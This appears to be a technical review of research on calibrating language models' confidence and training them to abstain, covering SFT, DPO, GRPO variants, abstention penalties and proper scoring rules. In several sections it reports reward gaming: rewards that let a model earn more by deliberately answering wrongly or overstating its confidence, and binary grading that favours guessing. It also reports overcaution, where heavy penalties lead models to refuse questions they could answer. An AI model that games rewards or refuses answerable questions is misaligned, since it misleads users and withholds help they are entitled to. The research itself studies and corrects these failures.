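If labelled answers and a proper scoring rule restore calibration, SFT should calibrate a model better than reinforcement learning or DPO on the same questions. *Know When You're Wrong* compared the three methods on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already gone through reinforcement learning. The researchers trained a separate copy of the model with each method for 1,600 steps, using 5,000 training examples from each of seven tasks.

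For the four classification tasks, they measured the probability of the chosen label relative to the other labels. For mathematics and trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", a variant of P(True).

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
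| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

*Averages over the seven tasks.*

Only SFT produced good calibration, and it also improved discrimination. The paper concludes that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but its results only partly support this. Both methods mostly left existing overconfidence in place rather than adding to it. ECE fell slightly under both, mainly because accuracy rose while confidence on most questions stayed near 1. AUROC fell under DPO and barely changed under GRPO.

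The DPO result might depend on the rejected responses, which were random wrong labels or empty strings. A more natural test would have used the model's own mistakes.

However, this choice cannot explain most of the difference from SFT. One of the tasks, BoolQ, consists of yes-or-no questions, so each has only one wrong label. The SFT and DPO models were almost equally accurate on it (89.3% and 89.2%), but the DPO model had a higher ECE (0.105, compared with 0.013) and a lower AUROC (0.76, compared with 0.84). The self-checks for mathematics and trivia also have only two possible answers, and the researchers trained them on pairs of right and wrong labels, not on empty strings.

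The DPO loss explains the calibration error better than the rejected responses do. The study used $\beta=0.05$, half the value in the earlier examples. If "yes" is right for 60% of the questions that a model cannot tell apart, DPO's optimum multiplies the odds of "yes" by $1.5^{20}$, or about 3,300, while SFT's optimum gives "yes" a probability of 0.6. GRPO used no preference pairs and left a similar calibration error, which also suggests that the rejected responses were not the main cause.

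The empty strings may still have done some harm. DPO reduced discrimination most on the mathematics problems, where AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.63. Training a model to prefer any answer to an empty string could have affected its self-checks, since answering and self-checking use the same weights. The mathematics AUROC is also imprecise because it depends on only about 80 wrong answers. None of the preference pairs came from people comparing ordinary replies, so the study is weak evidence about DPO as developers normally use it.

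SFT had an advantage too, because the test questions came from the same seven tasks as the training data. Its success also depended on training on the model's own correct solutions. Accuracy on GSM8K problems fell from 92.5% to 83.1% when the model was trained on the dataset's solutions, but rose to 94.6% when it was trained on its own.

Better calibration made the model's confidence easier to use. In one experiment, the model looked up documents for a trivia question whenever its confidence was below a threshold. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions the original model looked up rose only from 25% to 31%, because nearly all its confidence values were close to 0 or 1. After SFT, the share rose from 2% to 84%, so a developer could use the threshold to control how often the model looked up documents. With lookups on 58% of questions, the SFT model gained 95% as much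 accuracy as it did with lookups on every question.

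## Penalising wrong answers and letting the model abstain

The methods described so far change how confident a model is, but none directly rewards it for declining a question. Reinforcement learning can do this if a wrong answer receives a lower reward than "I don't know". Researchers have tested such rewards mainly on models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. A small penalty for wrong answers has mostly worked well, but a larger one can make a model stop answering even the questions it would get right.

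### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for any other reply. A guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore earns 0.01 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever the model believes about the answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use this grading.

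In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested how this grading affects attempts to reduce errors. They had four commercial models answer 4,326 factual questions twice and withhold the answer when the two replies disagreed. Errors fell in all four models, but so did accuracy, so a developer who chose between versions by accuracy would reject the one that made fewer errors. On the same questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although more than three quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong and GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors.

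Tests affect training only indirectly, through developers' choices of data and methods, whereas RLVR trains the model directly on right-or-wrong grades.

### The break-even chance

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses $\lambda$ points and an abstention earns 0. If the model's answer has a chance $p$ of being right, answering earns on average

$$p-\lambda(1-p)=(1+\lambda)\,p-\lambda$$

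This is positive only when

$$p>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

The model should therefore answer only above a threshold of 0.5 at $\lambda=1$, and 0.82 at $\lambda=4.5$.

Giving credit for abstaining has the same effect as penalising errors. If a right answer earns 1, an abstention $t$ and an error 0, subtracting $t$ from every score and dividing by $1-t$ gives 1, 0 and $-t/(1-t)$. A credit of 0.75 is thus equivalent to a penalty of 3. (The 2025 preprint gives 2 for this case, which is a slip.)

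The table shows what the penalty favours, using the model from the first section, which gets 60 of 100 questions right and always states 90% confidence. Scores are totals over the 100 questions.

| Penalty λ | Threshold | Original, answers all | B: abstains on a random half | C: answers only at 90% confidence | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 30 | 55 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 20 | 10 | 50 | 0 |
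| 4.5 | 0.82 | −120 | −60 | 32.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.91 | −340 | −170 | 5 | 0 |

Successor C scores best at every penalty above zero, while at $\lambda=4.5$ the original model would score best by abstaining on every question. A high penalty therefore rewards a model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, but it favours abstaining if the model lacks that ability.

### A penalty equal to the reward

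*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO with rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which corresponds to $\lambda=1$. If the replies sampled for a question contain more wrong answers than right ones, their average reward is negative, so an abstention scores above average and becomes more likely. If right answers outnumber wrong ones, abstentions become less likely. Under a right-or-wrong reward, abstentions and errors both get −1, so a group with no right answers provides no training signal.

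The researchers trained two models on questions from CRAG, a factual benchmark, and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets. The table gives averages over the four sets when the models had no retrieved documents.

| Model and reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy on answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, right-or-wrong | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% | 37% |
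| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, right-or-wrong | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthRL | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | 59% |

The right-or-wrong reward almost eliminated abstention, as expected from the argument about guessing. TruthRL removed most errors but moderately reduced the number of right answers. If the Llama model trained with the right-or-wrong reward had abstained at random on 48.5% of questions, it would have answered about 19% of all questions correctly, whereas TruthRL answered 31% correctly. With retrieved documents, the TruthRL version of Llama got 44.4% right and 18.8% wrong and abstained on 36.8%, while the right-or-wrong version got 52.2% right and 47.7% wrong.

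The model also abstained more often where it was likely to fail. On a subset of CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, the TruthRL version of Llama abstained 84.5% of the time, compared with 24.0% on all CRAG questions. On the mathematics problems of GSM8K, which were very different from the training questions, it abstained only 2.7% of the time, and its accuracy rose from 83.0% to 84.6%. R-Tuning, a supervised alternative, trains the model to say "I don't know" wherever none of 256 sampled answers was right. It did much worse on GSM8K, abstaining on 91.3% of the problems.

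Wei and colleagues grouped Llama's outputs by confidence and found that TruthRL had raised confidence further, but that far fewer of the confident outputs were wrong. So the improvement did not come from lower confidence, unlike in successor A.

The researchers also varied the reward for abstaining, using CRAG with retrieved documents. If an abstention earns $r$, answering pays when $2p-1>r$.

| Reward for abstaining | Break-even chance | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
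|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

*The last column follows from the published rates.*

Wei and colleagues conclude that a neutral reward of 0 for abstaining gives the best balance. But they judge the models by right answers minus wrong ones, which is the score that the neutral reward trains for. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, the model that earned 0.5 for abstaining comes out ahead. The best reward therefore depends on how much harm an error does.

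### Larger penalties

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained a separate model for each of several penalties, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. The table shows their results for Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems.

| Training penalty λ | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy on answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
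| 0 | 0 | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 95.8% |

The first increase in the penalty, from 0 to 1, gave by far the best trade-off. It removed 45% of the wrong answers and kept 99% of the right ones, which would meet Huang and colleagues' requirement that a safeguard keep at least 97%. Part of the drop in errors came from better formatting. Unreadable replies counted as wrong, and their share fell from 1.6% to 0.2%.

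The last increase in $\lambda$, from 5 to 10, removed 2.5 percentage points of errors but also 19 points of right answers, so about 88% of the answers that the model stopped giving had been right. This is roughly what the penalty should produce, since the threshold for answering rises from 0.83 to 0.91 and an answer with an 88% chance of being right then loses points on average.

The models did not always follow their thresholds. Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 2 removed about nine right answers for each error, although a threshold of 0.67 justifies losing at most two. As a result, the model trained at $\lambda=1$ also scored best when the test penalty was 2 or 5. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model with the penalty stated in its prompt, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across penalties, compared with 34 for the separate models.

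When a model abstains from a problem it would have got right, another model can still give the user the right answer. The researchers passed each MATH problem to the $\lambda=10$ model first, then to models with lower penalties until one answered. This cascade got 90.0% right and 10.0% wrong, using an average of 1.58 models per problem. It recovered the right answers lost to abstention, but it also brought back most of the errors. Without the $\lambda=0$ model, the cascade got 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong, and abstained on 4.6%.

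The other experiment used logic puzzles in which every character either always lies or always tells the truth. Qwen3-1.7B trained with a penalty of $\lambda=1$ got 77.5% of these right, abstained on 19.5% and got 3% wrong. The model trained without a penalty got about 84% right and nearly all the rest wrong. By the end of training, models with penalties from 1 to 10 abstained on about 5–15% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones. However, the hard puzzles were unusually easy to recognise because, before training, the model ran past the length limit on about 90% of them and only 25% of the easy ones.

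Training on the puzzles became unstable at high penalties. With $\lambda=10$, abstention on easy puzzles jumped to 97% around step 80, then fell back to 10% by step 300. With $\lambda=20$, the model ended up abstaining on everything. Mohamadi and colleagues interpret the recovery at $\lambda=10$ as evidence that the model had kept its ability to solve the puzzles and was learning when to use it. They do not explain why only the $\lambda=10$ run recovered.

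### Adjusting the reward to the question

A fixed reward for abstaining is the same whether the model could have answered the question easily or not at all. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this using the group of replies that GRPO already samples. If $n_c$ of the replies are right and $n_w$ are wrong, the success rate among attempts is $\hat p=n_c/(n_c+n_w)$. The method adds $1-2\hat p$ to the score of each abstention in the group, an adjustment that ranges from $+1$ when every attempt fails to $-1$ when every attempt succeeds.

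The correction has to be added after GRPO normalises the rewards. Suppose one of eight replies is right, five are wrong and two are abstentions. With TruthRL's rewards, the right answer gets a normalised score of 2.12 and each abstention gets 0.71. The correction, $1-2\hat p$, is 0.67. Using 0.67 as the reward for abstaining would raise the group's average and spread, which would lower the right answer's score to 1.54. The model would then learn less from a rare success on a hard question. Adding 0.67 after normalisation raises each abstention's score to 1.37 and leaves the right answer's at 2.12.

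This changes the strength of the training signal but not the threshold for abstaining, which stays at a 50% chance of answering correctly. The average reward under TruthRL already has the same sign as $n_c-n_w$, so both methods favour abstention when most attempts fail and discourage it when most succeed.

The measured benefit of the correction is small. Pan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on 656 CRAG questions and tested them on AbstentionBench, which has 31 datasets of answerable and unanswerable questions. They measured F1, which combines the share of abstentions that were justified with the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. Across the whole benchmark, the correction improved F1 on 17 of 31 datasets, close to what chance would produce. Accuracy was 72.6% with the correction and 72.7% without it. F1 averaged 71.9 with the correction, but in another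 test TruthRL alone averaged 72.45. Each result comes from a single training run, so these differences may be noise. F1 also doesn't show how many wrong answers remained.

### How a penalty can silence a model

The logic puzzles gave a first example of a model that stopped answering. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how this can happen even though answering some questions would earn more. Their argument starts with a model that first decides whether to answer. Let $\sigma(v)$ be its probability of answering, where $v$ is a logit, and let $q$ be the chance that its answer is right. The average reward is

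$$\sigma(v)\,m,\qquad m=(1+\lambda)\,q-\lambda$$

and training changes $v$ in proportion to the derivative

$$\sigma(v)\,\big(1-\sigma(v)\big)\,m$$

The first two factors are tiny when the model almost always abstains. Doubling the probability of answering from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 hardly changes the average reward, so the training signal is weak.

Developers usually expect the penalty for drifting from the original model to prevent extreme behaviour. If the original logit was $v_0$ and the penalty has weight $\beta$, it pushes $v$ by

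$$-\beta\,\sigma(v)\,\big(1-\sigma(v)\big)\,(v-v_0)$$

This contains the same two factors. As the model moves away, the distance $v-v_0$ grows slowly, while the factors in front of it shrink exponentially.

The table shows the size of each push for a model that originally answered 95% of the time, with $\lambda=4.5$ and $\beta=0.01$. The two question types, with chances of 20% and 90%, come from Che and colleagues' simulations.

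| Probability of answering | Shared factor | Reward push, 20% chance | Reward push, 90% chance | Pull towards original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.048 | −0.16 | +0.021 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.85 | +0.11 | +0.0074 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | −0.31 | +0.041 | +0.0046 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | −0.034 | +0.0045 | +0.00075 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | −0.00034 | +0.000045 | +0.000012 |

If the model had a separate logit for each question, the fading would do little harm. Training would lower the logit for a question with a 20% chance and raise it for one with a 90% chance. Che and colleagues prove that such a model ends up close to the correct threshold.

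A language model uses the same weights for all questions, so training on one question also changes its behaviour on others. With equal numbers of both types, the average reward for answering is $(-3.4+0.45)/2\approx-1.5$, so the part of the logit common to all questions falls. The model may have information about which questions it can answer, but to learn to use it, the model has to answer and receive rewards, and it answers less and less often. At a 1% probability of answering, about 92% of groups of eight replies contain no answer.

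The collapse can occur only if answering every question would lose points on average, which happens when the average chance of being right is below the threshold. In the example this average is 0.55, which is below the threshold of 0.82 at $\lambda=4.5$ but above the threshold of 0.5 at $\lambda=1$, so the collapse should not occur at $\lambda=1$.

A developer could easily miss the problem, because the reward rises throughout training. In the example, it rises from about −1.4 towards 0 as the model learns to abstain on every question, although answering only the questions it has a 90% chance of getting right would earn 0.225. In the simulation where the model had the clearest signal of which questions it could answer, the trained model answered none, while the best policy answered 47% of the questions.

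A stronger drift penalty helps only if it is much stronger than usual. Moving from answering 95% of the time to always abstaining adds $\ln 20\approx3.0$ to the divergence, which is a penalty of 0.03 points at $\beta=0.01$, and avoids a loss of about 1.4 points. A bonus for varied output fades in the same way. Measuring the divergence in the opposite direction would work, because the penalty would grow without limit as the probability of answering approached zero, but standard RLHF does not do this.

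### When normalisation replaces the penalty

GRPO adds another problem when answers become rare. Suppose that a group of $G$ replies contains one answer, with reward $r$, and $G-1$ abstentions. The average reward is $r/G$ and the standard deviation is $|r|\sqrt{G-1}/G$, so the answer's normalised score is

$$\frac{r-r/G}{|r|\sqrt{G-1}/G}=\pm\sqrt{G-1}$$

with a plus sign if the answer is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. The size of $r$ has cancelled out. In a group of eight, a wrong answer gets −2.65 whether the developer set the penalty at 1 or at 9. On average, the score of an answer is

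$$q\sqrt{G-1}-(1-q)\sqrt{G-1}=(2q-1)\sqrt{G-1}$$

which is positive whenever $q$ exceeds 0.5. Normalisation has replaced the chosen penalty by 1.

At $\lambda=4.5$, this affects every question that the model has a 50% to 82% chance of answering correctly. An answer with a 70% chance of being correct loses 0.65 points on average, but GRPO still trains the model to give it. Once the model answers often enough for several answers to appear in a group, the size of the penalty matters again and GRPO trains the model to abstain. The probability of answering such a question therefore tends to settle around $1/G$, so the group size determines how often the model abstains.

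Che and colleagues tested this part of the theory by training only a small answer-or-abstain component on top of a frozen Qwen2.5-1.5B. When answers were rare, the training signal did not depend on the penalty at any setting they tried. They also show that a common remedy for uninformative groups, discarding those with identical rewards and sampling new ones, does not prevent the collapse. Resampling makes each update larger but uses proportionally more samples.

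### The collapse in Qwen2.5

To test the theory on a complete language model, Che and colleagues trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B on short questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. They mixed questions the model usually got right with questions it usually got wrong, so that answering everything would lose points. The first token of each reply had to be a marker for either answering or refusing, which let the researchers read the probability of answering directly. They used a version of reinforcement learning without the normalisation step, so normalisation could not have caused the result.

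In all three runs, on 500 new questions of the kind the model usually got right, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps and to at most 0.00002 by step 8,000. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was right 94% to 97% of the time throughout training, so it had not forgotten the answers.

Penalties for errors on hard questions had made the model stop answering easy ones. In a control run with the same questions, random choices and drift penalty, but no reward signal from the questions that the model usually got wrong, the median probability of answering stayed at 1.000 in all three repetitions. At the end of the collapsed run, the reward gradient was 0 and the drift-penalty gradient was below $2\times10^{-10}$, while the reward gradient in the control was 108.

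One run with Qwen2.5-7B also collapsed within ten steps but later recovered. Its median probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps and began to rise between steps 6,300 and 7,900. By the end, the median was 1.0 but the mean was 0.65, so the model still declined many questions it could answer. Recovery is possible under the theory because the pushes become very small but never reach zero. However, many training runs would end long before this happened. Pan and colleagues trained for 20 steps, and Mohamadi and colleagues for at most about 300.

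### Applying the threshold after training

Che and colleagues' remedy is to take the decision to abstain out of training. The model answers every question and also gives a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. The reward is

$$\alpha\,y+1-(y-c)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. After training, the developer withholds any answer whose confidence is below $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. The last two terms reward a low Brier score. As in the earlier forecasting example, their average changes with $c$ at the rate $2(q-c)$, which doesn't fade when confidence is low.

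The term $\alpha y$ stops the model from increasing its reward by becoming less accurate. Without it, a calibrated model with a 30% chance of being right has an expected reward of $1-0.3\times0.7=0.79$, but it would get 0.91 if it lowered that chance to 10% and reported 10% as its confidence. With $\alpha=2$, the value used in the experiments, the expected reward is 1.39 at 30% and 1.11 at 10%, so the more accurate model gets the higher reward. Che and colleagues show that any $\alpha$ above 1 is enough.

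They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B this way on the same mixture of questions. Coverage rose from 0.47 to between 0.78 and 0.81, accuracy rose from 0.43 to 0.69, and the Brier score fell from 0.27 to 0.22. A single run with the 7B model ended with coverage of 0.98, accuracy of 0.94 and a Brier score of 0.05.

These results show that the model keeps answering, but they are weaker evidence that it abstains on the right questions. At an accuracy of 0.69, giving every answer a confidence of 0.69 would produce a Brier score of about 0.21. If the reported accuracy and Brier score cover the same questions, the smaller model's confidence was no better than this constant, and the larger model's was only slightly better. The confidence also came from a linear probe on the model's internal state, so it is unknown whether confidence stated in a reply would work as well.

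Mohamadi and colleagues' results on MATH, by contrast, favour their abstaining models over a model that had learned to state its confidence, with the threshold applied to that confidence afterwards. The two approaches scored equally well when errors carried no penalty, but the abstaining models scored higher at every penalty above zero. Thresholding works only as well as the confidence estimates it uses, and a probe may give better estimates than the model's stated confidence.

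Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, also left the answering model unchanged. They trained a small network on the model's internal activity to estimate, at each token, the chance that the final answer would be right, and stopped the reply when the estimate fell below a threshold. On hard mathematics problems, Phi-3 was right 16% of the time when it answered everything. When it abstained on 90% of the problems, its accuracy on the rest was 64%, compared with 34% for the other methods they tested. The method is clearly better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but at this setting the model correctly answers only 6.4% of all the problems, or 40% of those it originally solved. A developer can recover the other correct answers by lowering the threshold, without retraining the model.

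### When a collapse is likely

TruthRL and TIAR reduced errors without making their models abstain on every question, which Che and colleagues do not see as contradicting their own findings. Both methods use $\lambda=1$, so there is no larger penalty for normalisation to replace. Their training data may also have contained enough questions that the models could answer, especially with retrieved documents. Che and colleagues also warn that a model can collapse into abstention even while its reward rises.

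The published accuracies partly support this explanation. Before training, the Llama and Qwen models were right on 53% and 56% of the CRAG questions they answered with retrieved documents, above the threshold of 0.5. Without documents, they were right on only 47% and 39%, yet after training they still answered 55% and 34% of the questions. If Wei and colleagues also trained the models without documents, something else must explain why they didn't collapse in that setting.

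Mohamadi and colleagues' logic puzzles fit the theory better. Judging by the error rate of the model trained without a penalty, answering every puzzle would earn slightly more than zero at $\lambda=5$ but lose points at $\lambda=10$ and $\lambda=20$. Runaway abstention occurred only at those two penalties. Those runs had no drift penalty, so they can support only the claim that the reward signal fades. On MATH, answering everything would also lose points at $\lambda=10$, but that model abstained on only 34% of problems. A negative average score from answering everything makes runaway abstention possible but not certain. This score is easy to check before training by counting the model's right and wrong answers on the training questions.

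Che and colleagues demonstrated this in a narrow setting. Both models are from the Qwen2.5 family, the questions have short answers, and the researchers chose the mixture so that answering everything would lose points. Their proofs leave out some common features of training, such as limits on the size of each update, and do not fully cover an ordinary language model, which uses the same weights to decide whether to answer and to produce the answer. Their experiments do cover such a model, but force it to decide with its first token. The models in TruthRL and Reinforced Hesitation could reason before they abstained, which may have helped them tell hard questions from easy ones before the reward signal faded. Nobody has yet tested whether the rapid collapse seen in Qwen2.5 also occurs when a model can refuse in its own words.

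## Rewarding an accurate statement of confidence

Che and colleagues avoided runaway abstention by having the model answer every question and report its confidence. This works only if an accurate report earns more reward than an exaggerated one. Other researchers have trained models with 3 to 30 billion parameters to state their confidence in the reply itself. The results were good, but some of the rewards they tried let a model earn more by deliberately answering wrongly.

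### Why the true probability earns the most

Suppose an answer has a chance $p$ of being right and the model states a confidence of $c$. The expected Brier score is

$$p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2=c^2-2pc+p$$
$$=(c-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

Only the first term of the second line depends on $c$, and it is smallest at $c=p$. The other term, $p(1-p)$, is zero both for an answer that is certainly right and for one that is certainly wrong. This matters when training can change the answer as well as the confidence.

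The *logarithmic score* is another proper scoring rule. It gives $\ln c$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one, and higher is better. As $c$ rises, the expected score changes at the rate

$$\frac{p}{c}-\frac{1-p}{1-c}=\frac{p-c}{c(1-c)}$$

so it increases until $c$ reaches $p$ and decreases after that. The two rules differ in how they treat extreme confidence. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 99% instead of 60% costs 0.15 points on average under the Brier score and 1.18 under the logarithmic score. Stating 99.9% costs 0.16 and 2.09. The Brier score can never charge more than 1 point for an error, whereas the logarithmic penalty has no limit.

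Some plausible scores are not proper. Suppose the penalty is the absolute difference between the model's stated confidence $c$ and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the average penalty is $p+c(1-2p)$, which is lowest at $c=1$ whenever $p$ is above 0.5. A model with a 60% chance of being right would therefore learn to state 100% confidence.

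### Training only the confidence

The simplest approach trains only the model's stated confidence. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) had a model answer a question, fixed that answer as part of the input, and then had the model state its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. They trained the confidence tokens using PPO and the logarithmic score, clipping confidence slightly away from 0 and 1 to keep the logarithm finite. Since they did not train the answer's tokens, the model cannot increase its reward by changing the answer.

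The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA.

| Source of confidence | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, before training | 0.346 | 0.586 | 63.1% |
| Agreement among sampled answers | 0.113 | 0.821 | 62.2% |
| Probe on the network's activity | 0.019 | 0.817 | 59.3% |
| Stated, after PPO-M | 0.326 | 0.527 | 57.5% |
| Stated, after Rewarding Doubt | 0.023 | 0.859 | 63.1% |

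The trained model's stated confidence was almost as well calibrated as the probe and better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, and accuracy did not change. The comparison with PPO-M, which relies on a corrected reward model, also suggests how much training on checked answers helps. In two Qwen2.5 models and Gemma 2 9B, AUROC rose from about 0.6 to between 0.86 and 0.91, but ECE was still 0.09 to 0.15.

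Bani-Harouni and colleagues also tested the trivia-trained Llama model on two unfamiliar multiple-choice datasets. On MedQA, which contains medical questions, ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115 and AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.66. On CommonsenseQA, AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64, but ECE stayed at about 0.29. The model had learned something general about when it was likely to be wrong, though much less than its results on trivia suggest.

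### Rewarding the answer as well

Developers of reasoning models also want training to improve the answers. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore combined the usual reward for correctness with the Brier score. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), gives the reward

$$y-(y-c)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A calibrated model expects $p-p(1-p)=p^2$, which grows with $p$. The best strategy is therefore to give the answer most likely to be right and to state its true probability. Damani and colleagues prove this and show that other bounded proper scoring rules can replace the Brier score if correctness has enough weight. The unbounded logarithmic score cannot.

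They trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model with GRPO on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed zero, one or both of the relevant paragraphs from each question's supporting text, so that the training data would include questions the model could not reliably answer. The model reasoned, answered, analyzed its own uncertainty in writing and then stated its confidence as a number.

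Damani and colleagues trained one comparison model with only the correctness reward (RLVR). They also trained a second 7-billion-parameter model as a classifier to predict whether the RLVR model's answers were right. The unfamiliar questions came from six sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Unfamiliar sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
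|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLVR, answer's token probability | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

*The classifier shown was trained with cross-entropy.*

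On HotpotQA, the RLVR model's ECE and Brier score both equal its error rate of 0.37, so it must have stated nearly 100% confidence for every answer. RLCR lowered the Brier score to 0.21. A model that always stated 62% confidence would have scored 0.24, so most of the improvement came from lowering confidence overall, and a smaller part came from better separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

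AUROC is more impressive on unfamiliar questions, where it stayed at 0.68 while the classifier's fell to 0.58. But calibration was much worse, with an average ECE of 0.21 compared with 0.03 on HotpotQA.

In a second experiment on mathematics, RLCR matched RLVR's accuracy (72.7% against 72.9%) and cut ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, but its AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.78 for the classifier. Damani and colleagues closed that gap by first fine-tuning the model on 500 worked examples of uncertainty analysis, but accuracy on unfamiliar questions dropped to 43.8%, compared with 52.5% for RLVR.

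The written analysis improved calibration less than the reward did. When the HotpotQA model skipped the analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Prompting the RLVR model to write one reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

Damani and colleagues also checked whether the model's stated confidence levels were consistent. If several sampled answers to a question are mutually exclusive, their confidence levels should add up to at most 1. The sums were close to 1 on HotpotQA but above 1 on unfamiliar questions, so the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that could not all be right.

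### The same reward as an average over thresholds

The RLCR reward also follows from the abstention rewards in the previous section, where a threshold of $t$ corresponds to a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for errors. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) first trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with a random threshold stated in each prompt. The model's abstention rate hardly changed with the threshold, and the model abstained too often even when the stated penalty was zero. Mohamadi and colleagues had similar trouble with their single model that was given the penalty in its prompt.

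Wu and colleagues then had the model state a confidence $c$ and averaged the reward over all thresholds. They rescaled the rewards to 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and $2t-1$ for an abstention, which leaves the threshold unchanged. The model counts as answering when $t$ is at most $c$ and as abstaining otherwise. If every threshold is equally likely, the average reward is

$$\pm c+\int_c^1(2t-1)\,dt=\pm c+c-c^2$$

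with a plus sign for a right answer and a minus sign for a wrong one. That gives $2c-c^2=1-(1-c)^2$ for a right answer and $-c^2$ for a wrong one, exactly the rewards in RLCR. A model trained this way does not need to know the threshold, since its one number serves every user.

After training on mathematics, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 39.5% of BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems, compared with 36.1% for a model trained for correctness alone. Its AUROC was 0.90 compared with 0.79, and its Brier score was 0.16 compared with 0.52. If it had stated its average accuracy as its confidence on every problem, its Brier score would have been 0.24, so on this test its stated confidence was considerably more informative than that average.

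PPO also trains a second network, the *critic*, to predict the reward. Wu and colleagues tested the critic's predictions as a measure of confidence. On BeyondAIME, these predictions had a slightly lower AUROC (0.88) but a much lower calibration error (0.06 against 0.18). They transferred less well to factual questions.

Wu and colleagues describe calibration as a skill that transfers to subjects the model knows little about. On the obscure facts of SimpleQA, their results support this only for discrimination, the ability to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. AUROC, which measures discrimination, rose from 0.56 to 0.70, but the model got 6% of the questions right and still had a calibration error of 0.46. Its Brier score was 0.34, worse than the 0.05 it would have received by stating 6% confidence in every answer.

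They also trained models to state a confidence for each step of a solution, although they checked only the final answer. The reward used the lowest step confidence as the confidence in the whole solution, which favored assigning the lowest confidence to the weakest step. AUROC for individual steps, with GPT-5 judging correctness, rose from 0.62 to 0.79.

### Whether the Brier term costs accuracy

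Damani et al. and Wu et al. found almost no loss of accuracy, but Ma, Wen et al. (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that training for accuracy conflicts with training for calibration when a model is overconfident. Such a model can lower its average confidence by producing more low-confidence responses, which are more often wrong.

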